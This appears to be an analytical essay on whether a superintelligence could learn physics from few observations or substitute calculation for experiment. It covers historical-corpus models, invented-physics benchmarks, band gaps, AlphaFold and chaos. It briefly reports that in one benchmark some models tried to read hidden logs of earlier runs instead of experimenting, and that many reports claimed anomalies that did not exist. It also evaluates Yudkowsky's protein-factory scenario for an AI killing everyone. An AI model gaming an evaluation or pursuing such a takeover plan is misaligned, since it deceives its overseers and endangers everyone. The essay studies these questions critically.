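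It first concedes that a machine could learn a good deal from a few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near its middle will shift further across the image than markings near its edge, some will vanish on one side, and new ones will appear on the other. From this a machine could work out that it is looking at a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame would introduce the idea of acceleration. After that the returns diminish quickly, and better equipment does not necessarily help, since a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on is no more use than a toy one.

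Newton's theory holds that all masses attract one another, but the attraction between two apples is too weak for a webcam to detect. Footage of two apples falling side by side shows them dropping at the same rate and getting no closer together, which looks like evidence against the theory. The force between two masses is G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where G is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units and r is the distance between them. For two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart, the force is 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which gives each apple an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared towards the other.

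titotal left out that last division, so the post's acceleration is too small by a factor of about ten. With the right figure, the apples would take about 30 hours to meet if they were alone in empty space, and not the five days in the post. The conclusion survives. In ten seconds each apple would move 1.3 nanometres towards the other, the width of about a dozen hydrogen atoms. If each pixel covers a millimetre, that is about a millionth of a pixel. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times the force.

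To measure this attraction, Henry Cavendish had to remove everything else that might move the objects. In the 1790s he used lead balls of about 160 kg and a rod hanging from a wire thin enough for a very small force to twist. He enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts. Such a measurement requires a deliberate experiment. A machine that only watches cannot shut out draughts, and it might never learn that air exists.

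Even without the breeze, many other theories would explain the falling apple. The ground might pull on everything equally. Objects might have some invisible property, like electric charge, that draws them downwards. The camera might be in a spaceship accelerating upwards. The machine would have to suppose that something about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple lies out of view to explain the fall by the mutual attraction of masses. It also couldn't tell that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because gravity near the Earth's surface changes by only about three parts in ten million over a fall of one metre.

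The spaceship is an awkward example for titotal, because Einstein started from the same idea. In 1907 he realised that a person in a closed room could not tell gravity from acceleration, and he spent the next eight years developing it into general relativity. A machine that listed the spaceship among its possible explanations would have taken the same first step, but it would have no reason to prefer that explanation to the others.

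The observations that gave people a reason to prefer general relativity to Newton's theory came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds more per century than Newton's theory predicts (the post says 38). An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. Light that grazes the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers could check only during an eclipse. In webcam video of an apple, both effects would be too small to detect.

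The post ends by revealing that its pictures of an apple and some grass come from computer graphics projects whose code includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A machine that confidently derived relativity from those pictures would be wrong about the world that produced them.

Some readers on LessWrong objected that Newton's theory only seems simpler because people learn it first, and that Einstein's equation might be just as short to a mind fully familiar with curved geometry. titotal agreed that relativity could be the simplest explanation for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but not for someone with three frames. The reader who pressed the objection hardest declined to defend the claim about three frames. He said he already believed that Yudkowsky sometimes made statements much stronger than his larger point required, and that these turned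 out to be false when examined closely.

If a superintelligence could run through all reasonably simple mathematics, it would have general relativity on its list before it saw any apple. The weak version of the claim, that it would consider the theory, is therefore probably true, but seeing the apple contributes almost nothing. The strong version, that the frames would give it good reason to believe the theory, is false. Neither version describes a real AI, which can read about relativity in a textbook. The practical question is how far a machine could get on problems whose answers are not in any textbook, using observations that people made for other purposes.

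### Puzzles with a designer

In 2009 a LessWrong member offered as a demonstration a program by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell, which analysed the motion of pendulums and springs and found quantities that stay constant, such as energy. Another member replied that the researchers had already done the hard part by picking objects heavy enough that air resistance hardly mattered, reducing the motion to a few numbers, and telling the program to look for constants. The member compared this to supplying 89 of the 90 bits in the answer and then marvelling when the machine found the last one. Yudkowsky called the work "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed that it didn't support his claim.

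In June 2022 a member ran a contest based on the story. He posted a file of binary data as an imaginary message from aliens and gave people two weeks to work out what had produced it, but they needed only two days. One participant recognised how the file encoded numbers, others noticed relationships between neighbouring numbers or patterns over longer distances, and another posted a full and correct solution.

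The program behind the message keeps a queue of numbers. If the absolute value of the first number is greater than 2, the program halves the number and sends it to the back. Otherwise it takes the first two numbers, x and y, and adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the back. Nobody would guess these rules from a glance at the file, so working them out so quickly was impressive.

But the solvers had advantages that a mind studying nature would lack. They knew that a person had made the puzzle and meant it to be solvable. The numbers were in the standard format that nearly all computers use for decimals. The file also recorded every step the program took, whereas a scientist usually gets a few measurements of a much larger system. The organiser counted the result as a point in favour of intelligence but thought the puzzle was a little too easy, and recommended that any future contest use a stranger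 encoding and omit some of the data.

He also explained that such a puzzle could be made almost impossible by publishing the output of a cryptographic random-number generator, a short program that turns a secret key into digits that look random. If the key is 256 bits long, several hundred digits of output are normally enough to single it out, and Solomonoff induction would soon predict the rest. A real machine would have to try up to 10⁷⁷ keys unless it found a flaw in the generator. So even plentiful data can contain information that would take too much computation to extract. The limit Yudkowsky cites is on what an infinitely powerful reasoner could learn, and real machines may fall far short of it.

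### Repeating Einstein's discovery

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that gives the machine much more information. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did four years later. *The Einstein Test* (2025) makes a similar proposal and argues that machines able to reproduce celebrated discoveries would at least match some of the greatest human minds. Passing would show that a machine can develop a deep new theory from existing evidence, but not that a webcam is enough, since the model would have the results of three centuries of experiments.

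The best current models can't take the test because they have read about relativity many times, so researchers train new ones on old books and newspapers. Michael Hla built GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). According to its description page, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he first trained it on 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) written before 1900, then on more physics texts. In the last stage, he gave it experimental results that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the way light knocks electrons out of metal, and rewarded it for reasoning about why the old theories failed. *GPT-1905*, which he released under the name mhla, describes a version trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905.

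Hla did some of the work for his model by choosing the puzzles himself. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results, and part of their achievement was recognizing which ones meant that the foundations were wrong.

The largest such model described so far is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Einstein had published relativity by then, so Talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test, but researchers could test whether it can come up with later advances, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's theory of computation.

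The team has already tested whether the model can learn to program from examples, although its training text predates digital computers. It barely can, and all its correct programs are either one line long or small changes to an example. For the best one, the model was shown a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The change is tiny, but it suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse a process.

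Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a third model, TypewriterLM, and compared it with the others in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their measures included each model's score on the harder part of a multiple-choice school science test, where guessing gets about 25%, and how many historical events from before its own cutoff it could describe and date correctly.

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Science questions answered correctly | Past events recalled |
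|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 4 billion | 2025 | 51.6% | not tested |

GPT-1900 does no better than chance at school science, so if it fails to discover relativity, we learn nothing about whether a capable machine could. Old text is scarce, and much of it is full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that training a model on ordinary machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the benefit of training it on text transcribed by hand. They estimate that over a trillion tokens of historical text exist, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which was far from being able to do physics research.

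A success would also be hard to trust, because later text can slip into the training data. An early version of Talkie could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed in the 1930s. TypewriterLM produced facts about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced them to a journal that library records dated by its first issue, which appeared before 1913. A few pages about curved space could get in the same way. The researchers also need modern AI models to help train these systems to answer questions, and those models could pass on the answer to Hassabis's question.

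### Did Einstein need more data?

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026) argues from history that language models would fail the test. Many AI researchers think of discovery as compression, the search for a short rule that fits a mass of data. Zahavy points out that Newton's theory already fit almost all the data Einstein had. Experiments had confirmed one of the main assumptions in Newton's account of falling bodies to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A machine that learned by reducing its prediction errors would therefore have had very few errors to learn from.

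Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's premises, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. He calls such models "structurally incapable" of forming those premises themselves, because Einstein got them by imagining physical situations and language models have only text. He proposes giving them a simulated physical world to reason with.

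This history supports Yudkowsky more than it might seem to. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had an equation very close to the right one, but they dropped it because they wrongly believed that it contradicted Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein found the mistake two years later without needing any new data, so a better reasoner might have finished in 1913. But he already had Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, precise evidence that all bodies fall at the same rate, and experiments that had failed to find any change in the speed of light. Generations of physicists had collected all this by isolating one effect at a time. Einstein is a good example of how much a great mind can do with existing evidence, provided that others have already gathered the right evidence.

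In July 2026, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues found in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that no AI had yet discovered a new physical principle or successfully invented a new mathematical framework for physics. AI had predicted the shapes of proteins and found some new formulas, which they regard as shallower kinds of discovery. They think AI lacks the skill of judging which of many new ideas is worth years of effort. They don't blame a lack of creativity, since AI had already refuted well-known mathematical conjectures with constructions nobody expected. Scientists rarely write down how they judge ideas, so models have little to learn this skill from.

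They also discuss the possibility that machines pass tests like Hassabis's and still make no comparable advance in real physics. The remaining laws might then be too complicated to state simply, or too hard to test. In that case a superintelligence would face the same obstacle, and more intelligence might not remove it.

### Worlds with invented laws

Researchers can also stop a model from remembering the answer by testing it on invented physical laws. Several groups did this in 2026 and let their models run experiments, so the results also show how well a machine chooses what to observe.

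For their paper *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026), of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), built five simulated worlds. The worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect, and each has about five rules that don't hold on Earth. An AI system called Albert proposes several hypotheses, picks one, tests it with the instruments provided, and repeats this for up to 24 hours. Using GPT-5.5 as its language model, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. Using Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal rule but only two in chemistry. With either model, it found no more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and there were some rules it didn't find with any model.

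The scoring was generous. Rowstron and Chadha counted the best of three runs and deducted no points for false rules, so a model that found three rules and made up two others would score the same as one that reported only the three. They also had to hide the logs of earlier runs, because some models had tried to read them instead of doing the experiments.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests models more strictly, in 22 worlds with strange laws of motion. A model places particles and takes slightly noisy measurements of their motion. To pass, it must then submit both a correct explanation in words and a program that correctly predicts new paths. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds in a single attempt and 50% when given five, while GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%. The models did worst in worlds with important hidden features, such as invisible particles or an extra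 dimension, which are the kind of thing the people in Yudkowsky's story worked out from a picture.

GPT-5.5 predicted the particles' paths most accurately, but Claude Opus 4.7 explained the laws slightly better. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust its numbers to fit the data. Given the same number of experiments, both models produced better theories when they chose the experiments themselves than when the researchers had a computer place the particles at random.

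In these studies the model knew that there were laws to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested models without telling them this. The researchers put 12 models into a simulated room with balls and boxes, told them to explore freely, and didn't mention that one law of physics had been changed in 14 of the 15 scenes. To count as a discovery, a report had to state the altered law correctly and back it with experiments. GPT-6-Astra managed this in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. When the researchers told GPT-6-Astra that laws might differ and gave it a clue about each scene, its rate rose to 28.6%. The study didn't include any of Anthropic's Fable models. In August, the newsletter Import AI (2026) had reported that Fable showed some creative intuition on DiG-bench, a set of 70 games whose rules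 and aims the player has to discover.

The two best performers failed in opposite ways. Claude Opus 5 described the altered law correctly in 16.7% of its runs but never supported its whole report with adequate experiments. GPT-6-Astra almost always had evidence for what it wrote, but it often stopped at a partial finding, such as that two particular red balls attracted each other, without checking how the attraction changed with distance. Having the right hypothesis and having good grounds for it were separate skills here, as titotal had argued they were in principle. In the one scene with ordinary physics, 36% of all reports claimed an anomaly that didn't exist or gave an explanation that the evidence didn't support.

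GPT-6-Astra sometimes identified something odd, proposed a possible cause and designed an experiment to rule out the alternative. In one scene, two balls swapped colours when they collided. The balls could have exchanged colours, or each could have flipped between red and blue, so the model made two red balls collide. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping. The example is far simpler than relativity, but it counts against Zahavy's view that language models are structurally incapable of inventing an explanation for a surprise.

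No one has a superintelligence to test, so these scores can't show where its limits would be. The reasons the models failed are more informative. GPT-6-Astra used only about 40 of its 100 turns, and Yang and colleagues found no improvement when they allowed it 500. It stopped when it could have collected more data, so a better reasoner in the same room would probably have discovered more. But equipment also mattered. The models could build their own instruments, such as a pendulum for checking whether gravity was tilted. When the researchers removed only this ability, GPT-6-Astra's rate of discovery fell from 16.7% to 4.8%.

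## Can calculation take the place of experiment?

The models in Yang's simulated room had to discover the laws of physics for themselves, but a machine that can read the internet could find the equations for ordinary matter in textbooks, which have contained them for about a century. If everything from a solar cell to a virus obeys those equations, perhaps the machine could calculate what any new material or drug will do without a laboratory, though titotal argues that such calculations are often infeasible. If the machine could do them, Kelly's main objection to thinkism, that science needs experiments, would be much weaker.

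### One equation and too many electrons

titotal's example is the band gap, a range of energies that the electrons in a material cannot have. The width of the gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. Physicists measure it in electronvolts (eV), and diamond's is about 5.5 eV. In principle, anyone can find it by solving a single equation, which Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926.

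Electrons repel one another, so nobody can solve the equation for one electron at a time. The solution has to give a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons together. On a coarse grid with 10 points in each direction, an electron could be in 1,000 places, so one electron needs 1,000 numbers and two need a million. The 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, need 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Symmetries reduce the count, but it is still too large for a computer to store, and solving the equation requires more than storing the state.

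Physicists therefore approximate. Their most popular approach, density functional theory (DFT), works with the density of electrons at each point and estimates the effect of their repulsion. The simplest version, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform soup. A more accurate method, GW, also calculates how the other electrons shift around each one and partly screen its charge. The running time grows roughly as N³ for LDA and N⁴ for GW, where N is the number of electrons. If a computer with 128 processor cores needs a minute to run LDA on 100 electrons, and the methods differ only in how they grow, the times are as follows:

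| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Ten thousand electrons is not many. A protein of 300 amino acids has about 13,000, even counting only the outer electrons that take part in bonding.

### How wrong the answers are

LDA often gets the gap wrong by a factor of two or more. For GW, titotal uses results from the 2006 paper *Quasiparticle Self-Consistent GW Theory*, by van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev. Their version differed from the measured gap by 7% for calcium oxide, 11% for zinc oxide and 8% for diamond, which has one of the simplest crystal structures. titotal had asked how long it would take to calculate the gap of any given material to within 1%. No existing method can guarantee that accuracy in a practical time.

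Van Schilfgaarde and colleagues are more optimistic in the paper. They knew that much of the error came from holding the atomic nuclei still in their calculation. Real nuclei vibrate even at absolute zero, which lowers diamond's band gap by about 0.3 eV and accounts for roughly two-thirds of the error.

Calculations have improved since then, but the most accurate ones require far more computing. Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, compared several methods with measured band gaps. On the 94 materials that every method could handle, the best version of GW was wrong by 0.3 eV on average, and the best ordinary DFT method by nearly 0.6 eV. The GW calculations used several million processor hours. The team tried the best version only on crystals whose repeating unit has six atoms or fewer, and it finished on only 101 of 171,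 mostly because the computers ran out of memory or time on the rest. Some of its accuracy is also luck, as with diamond, where it gives 5.64 eV, close to the measured value, because two errors nearly cancel.

Some of the worst disagreements probably came from errors in the experiments. One laboratory had reported a gap of 5.5 eV for beryllium selenide, while Großmann and colleagues calculated about 4 eV. They then found an X-ray study that had measured 3.8 eV, and concluded that the first laboratory had measured a different quantity. So a good calculation can reveal a bad measurement, although here it took another measurement to make the case convincing.

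A calculation can also be right for an idealised material but wrong for the real one. For one form of copper sulphide, one GW method gave no band gap, whereas experiments suggest 1.1 to 1.2 eV. The calculation was for a perfect crystal, while real samples have atoms out of place and the wrong proportions of copper and sulphur. titotal makes the same point about a block of silicon. Even someone who could solve Schrödinger's equation exactly could not state the block's band gap without knowing its temperature, pressure and impurities, which have to be measured.

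### Does worst-case difficulty matter?

A more sweeping version of the argument comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The writer and technologist Ramez Naam used it to argue against an intelligence explosion. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only 1.41 times as intelligent as the team (the square root of 2). That is about 70% of the AI's own intelligence, so improvement would gradually stop.

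The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen quotes this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and finds it baffling, since an AI could produce an AI at 100% of its own level by copying itself. Naam also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, but an AI that needed more could buy or build it.

Gwern objects more broadly that complexity theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and hardly anyone needs those. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. No known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Yet people have found the exact answer for a case with 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1.9 million places around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

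Small advantages can also be decisive in a contest. Chess gets steeply harder as players look further ahead, for machines as well as people. Yet Gwern calculated that the best chess program of 2016, which had not solved chess, would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and won a five-game match 99.8% of the time.

A LessWrong reader replied to *Complexity No Bar to AI* that complexity is still a decent guide to what is hard, especially if the question is how hard it is, on average, to get an approximate answer. That is the right question about band gaps, and titotal had already asked it. LDA and GW are approximations, and their errors occur in everyday crystals that nobody chose for their difficulty. Gwern's essay therefore weakens Naam's argument much more than titotal's.

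titotal has no proof that better approximations don't exist. Most people would guess that physicists won't still be using GW after another century of work. Some newer versions of GW already scale as N³, and a large quantum computer might represent the electrons directly instead of listing every arrangement. titotal accepts that both the algorithms and the hardware may improve, but asks how anyone who hasn't studied quantum chemistry could be sure that a superintelligence would find a good enough shortcut. Nobody knows where the limit lies, so both sides should be less confident.

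### What happened with protein folding

Protein folding, a famous problem of this kind, has since been solved. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain could not find its shape by trying every arrangement. If each of 100 links could take just three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) arrangements. In the 1990s mathematicians proved that simplified versions of protein folding belong to the same hard class as the travelling salesman problem. Naam said that even some important cases of protein folding were exponentially difficult.

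This mattered to the argument about superintelligence because Yudkowsky's best-known scenario depends on it. In that scenario, an AI designs proteins, emails their DNA sequences to a company that makes them to order, and gets somebody to mix the results into the beginnings of a tiny factory. Yudkowsky recalled in 2022 that critics used to ask how he knew even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers, and said that this question became less common after AlphaFold 2.

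Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. The organisers give each team the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. It scored 87 on the hardest group of proteins, compared with the 40 or less that winners before 2018 had usually scored. By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

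DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over about five decades, rather than having it simulate atoms from the laws of physics. AlphaFold 2 also compares each protein with related proteins in other species. If two distant links in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded shape. Natural proteins are also easier to predict than the mathematicians' worst cases, because evolution has mostly kept chains that fold reliably.

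Later models, such as AlphaFold 3 (2024) and its rivals, also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and one another. Biologists use related models to design proteins that do not exist in nature, and for some tasks they now find one that works after making a few dozen candidates instead of screening many thousands. The models are less reliable about proteins with no fixed shape, how a protein moves as it works, and the effect of changing a single amino acid. A predicted shape also leaves open most of what a drug developer needs to know, such as whether a molecule that binds to the protein will be safe in a living body. As of 2026, laboratories still make and test the molecules designed with these models.

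The sceptics who treated exponential difficulty as a barrier were wrong, which is a good reason to discount the same argument in future. The rationalists were right that a clever enough method might avoid the brute-force calculation, and an ordinary AI program was enough to do it. But the 170,000 structures it learned from came from laboratories, so the episode is poor evidence that a mind could have done the same from the laws of physics alone. It is also weaker support for Yudkowsky's scenario than he suggests. Nobody has built the tiny factories he has in mind, which the engineer Eric Drexler first proposed, so a machine would have no measurements from which to learn how they behave.

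### Learning to imitate the simulation

Materials scientists are trying to repeat AlphaFold's success. They run DFT on a large number of materials and train a model to predict the resulting energies and the forces on the atoms. The trained model needs a tiny fraction of the computation that DFT does, so it can simulate far more atoms for far longer.

These models are now good enough for everyday use. In tests published in January 2026, *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* reports that the PET-OAM model was the most accurate overall at predicting how strongly materials resist changing shape, and close to the best at predicting how strongly they resist being squeezed. The paper also warns that the test data and the training data usually come from DFT runs with different settings. Part of any model's error on such a test may therefore come from differences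 between two sets of calculations, neither of which measures a real material.

Training a model on DFT mostly solves the problem of time but not the problem of accuracy, because a model that learns only from DFT also learns its mistakes. Großmann and colleagues describe growing concern about this among materials scientists. One remedy is to retrain the model on a small set of more accurate calculations, which is partly why Großmann's team wanted to know which computationally demanding method to trust. AlphaFold had an advantage here because it was trained on measurements.

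Even rough simulations, however, can help researchers narrow down their options. titotal describes how researchers start with thousands of candidate materials, rule out 90% of them with a quick calculation, apply a slower one to the rest, and make only the last few in the laboratory. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced a list of 380,000 new crystals that it predicted would be stable, and said that other laboratories had already made 736 of them independently. This fits MIRI's claim that clever thinkers find ways to test less. In some fields, calculation has greatly reduced the number of experiments needed for a discovery, but researchers still have to do some.

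### Chaos

Unlimited computing power would still leave some things unpredictable. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in what one knows about the starting point grows exponentially, so that forecasts soon become worthless even if the equations are exact. In work for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how soon this happens to a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table:

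1. Take two possible paths of the ball that are a small distance d apart when they reach a disk of radius R. Because the disk is curved, the ball would meet a slightly different slope on each path. The two slopes differ by an angle of at least d/R (in radians).
2. Bouncing doubles the difference, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other.
3. By the time the ball has crossed the gap L to the next disk, the paths are at least d × 2L/R apart.

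With disks 2 cm in radius and gaps of 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by at least 5, so 12 bounces multiply it by about 244 million. An initial uncertainty the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) grows to 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball might hit the next disk in the middle or miss it altogether.

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces. He argues that the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics makes it impossible to know the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width. This is wrong, because the principle restricts heavy objects much less than light ones. For a steel pinball of about 80 grams, quantum uncertainty alone would not prevent prediction until roughly 20 bounces. But the mistake hardly affects the argument, because the ball's motion is chaotic, and knowing its position millions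 of times more precisely lets us predict only eight or ten more bounces.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply this to the weather and to human behavior. They say that after about ten days, weather simulations predict worse than the historical average does. They acknowledge that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed, and that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, which is why we know London will be colder next January than next July. But they point to evidence that neurons can behave chaotically, and think this might make people harder to manipulate, since a manipulator wants to know how the victim will respond.

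### Control instead of prediction

Skilled pinball players, as Heninger says, catch the ball on a flipper, aim for ramps that return it safely, and keep it away from the chaotic part of the table. They do not try to forecast twelve bounces. Critics on LessWrong thought this undermined the argument. In a comment under *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one of them argued that the calculation does not limit anyone's score, because a player who can control the ball does not need long forecasts.

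The physicist Freeman Dyson attributed the general idea to John von Neumann, who hoped to manage the weather this way: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." One of the commenter's examples is the superheated plasma in a fusion reactor, which is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if fast, fairly simple electronics did not keep correcting it. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which normally moves chaotically but stands upright if shaken fast enough. The same essay objects to the argument from chaos on the grounds that if unpredictable systems made planning impossible, humans could not plan either.

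These replies rebut the idea that chaos would keep a superintelligence near the human level. People cope with weather they can't predict by building roofs, and con artists deceive people without any model of their neurons. But controlling the reactor requires sensors and magnets that are in place and act continually. A reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* noted that anyone who loses contact with a chaotic system also loses control of it. So the appeal to control supports the idea that a machine could be powerful if it already has equipment in the world and can watch what happens, but not that it could think everything through in advance and get it right the first time.

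The remaining reply is that an intelligent agent chooses which problems to solve. titotal went through Yudkowsky's scenario step by step, from the emailed DNA to the simultaneous death of everyone on Earth, and estimated a more than 99% chance that calculation would fail on at least one step. A reader answered that if one plan is proven unworkable, the AI only has to find another that nobody has thought of. titotal replied that one could defend any claim this way, such as that a newly started AI with no outside connection could kill everyone within a minute with gamma rays.

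An AI trying to take over needs only one plan that works, and it would naturally avoid plans that depend on impossible calculations, so the failure of Yudkowsky's example is weak evidence against other plans. But "it would think of something" isn't evidence that a workable plan exists. Yudkowsky had presented his scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so the scenario itself has to be feasible. titotal claimed only that this route to takeover would probably fail without many experiments, not that AI could never take over.

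### An argument that machine intelligence is impossible

Some sceptics go much further. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), argue that no machine can ever match human intelligence, and they say the reasons are mathematical. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher, so neither is a stranger to the subject. In outline, they argue as follows:

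1. The only way to build a machine as intelligent as a person is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain is a complex system, so nobody can emulate it, and a machine with human-level intelligence is impossible.

They apply the conclusion to "vertebrates such as crows" as well as to people, and say that they mean "not ever". They compare hoping to build such a machine to hoping to build a perpetual motion machine. They argue that any future advance in mathematics that could help would have to be more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that physicists as great as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never come.

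William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, answered them in a review, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He notes that "cannot" in the third step might mean either that no mathematical method known today can model a complex system or that no such method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim but give evidence only for the weaker one. Mathematicians sometimes prove that a thing is impossible, as Turing did in 1936 for a general test of whether a program will ever stop, but Rapaport finds no such proof in the book. He regards its appeal to Feynman and Heisenberg as an appeal to authority. No law forbids intelligent machines in the way that well-established laws of physics forbid perpetual motion.

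Rapaport also doubts that a perfect model is necessary. People hold conversations and drive cars with a very incomplete understanding of the world, and a self-driving car only has to be safer than a human driver. This weakens the second step as well as the third. Chaos may well make it impossible to predict what a particular person will say next Tuesday, but a machine can be intelligent without predicting that, just as one person can be as clever as another without being able to predict the other's thoughts.

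The first step of the argument has held up least well. GPT-6-Astra, which designed its own experiments in Yang's simulated room, does not emulate anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith also thought no one could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Rapaport wrote in the summer of 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already did so.

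Cegłowski's complaint about long chains of abstract reasoning applies as much to Landgrebe and Smith as to anyone at MIRI. They also leave less room for doubt than Yudkowsky did when he discussed how much a mind could learn from its data, because they claim that no one could ever build an intelligent machine.

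## Would experiments hold a superintelligence back?

Calculation can replace some experiments, but the rest still take time. In his essay on The Technium, Kelly gives this as the reason little would change on the day after a smarter-than-human machine arrived. A cell's metabolism runs at the same speed however clever the biologist is. A faster computer can speed up a simulated cell, but someone must then check the simulation against a real one. Physicists need colliders to learn about subatomic particles, and Kelly thinks even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. He agrees that AI could greatly speed up science, but he doesn't expect the big discoveries to come within a day, or even a year.

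Testing an idea can take much longer than coming up with it. Peter Higgs and other physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and experimenters found it in 2012, after building a collider 27 kilometres around. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after eleven months spent mostly on testing and manufacturing. An infinitely fast designer would have saved two days, although a better thinker might also have shortened the years of work on related viruses that made the quick design possible.

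### How much does waiting cost?

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the parts of a program that can't use extra processors limit how much those processors can speed it up. This limit, now called Amdahl's law, also applies to research. Suppose people spend six years of a ten-year project thinking and four waiting for experiments. If they think s times faster, the project takes 6/s + 4 years, or 4.06 years if they think a hundred times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would only shorten it to four years, making the project 2.5 times faster. MIRI's imaginary nation of very fast scientists would also need four years.

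So extra speed soon stops helping, but better thinking can still help if it reduces the waiting. If the scientists choose their experiments so well that they wait one year instead of four, the whole project takes a year, and the speed-up is tenfold.

| Share of the project spent waiting | Speed-up from infinitely fast thought | Speed-up if the waiting also falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 times | 5 times |
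| 40% | 2.5 times | 10 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 40 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 400 times |

Amdahl's law describes a single project, and an AI that can copy itself could start thousands at once. Each would still take years, but the results would all arrive together. Running projects in parallel helps less when one experiment depends on another. A biologist who needs five rounds of mouse experiments, each lasting six months and designed using the results of the one before, must wait two and a half years no matter how many mice are available.

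### Ways to wait less

Michael Anissimov, a futurist who had worked for Yudkowsky's institute, answered Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013). He suggested that a superintelligence could choose better experiments, run them faster and in parallel, and learn more from each one. A higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to discover.

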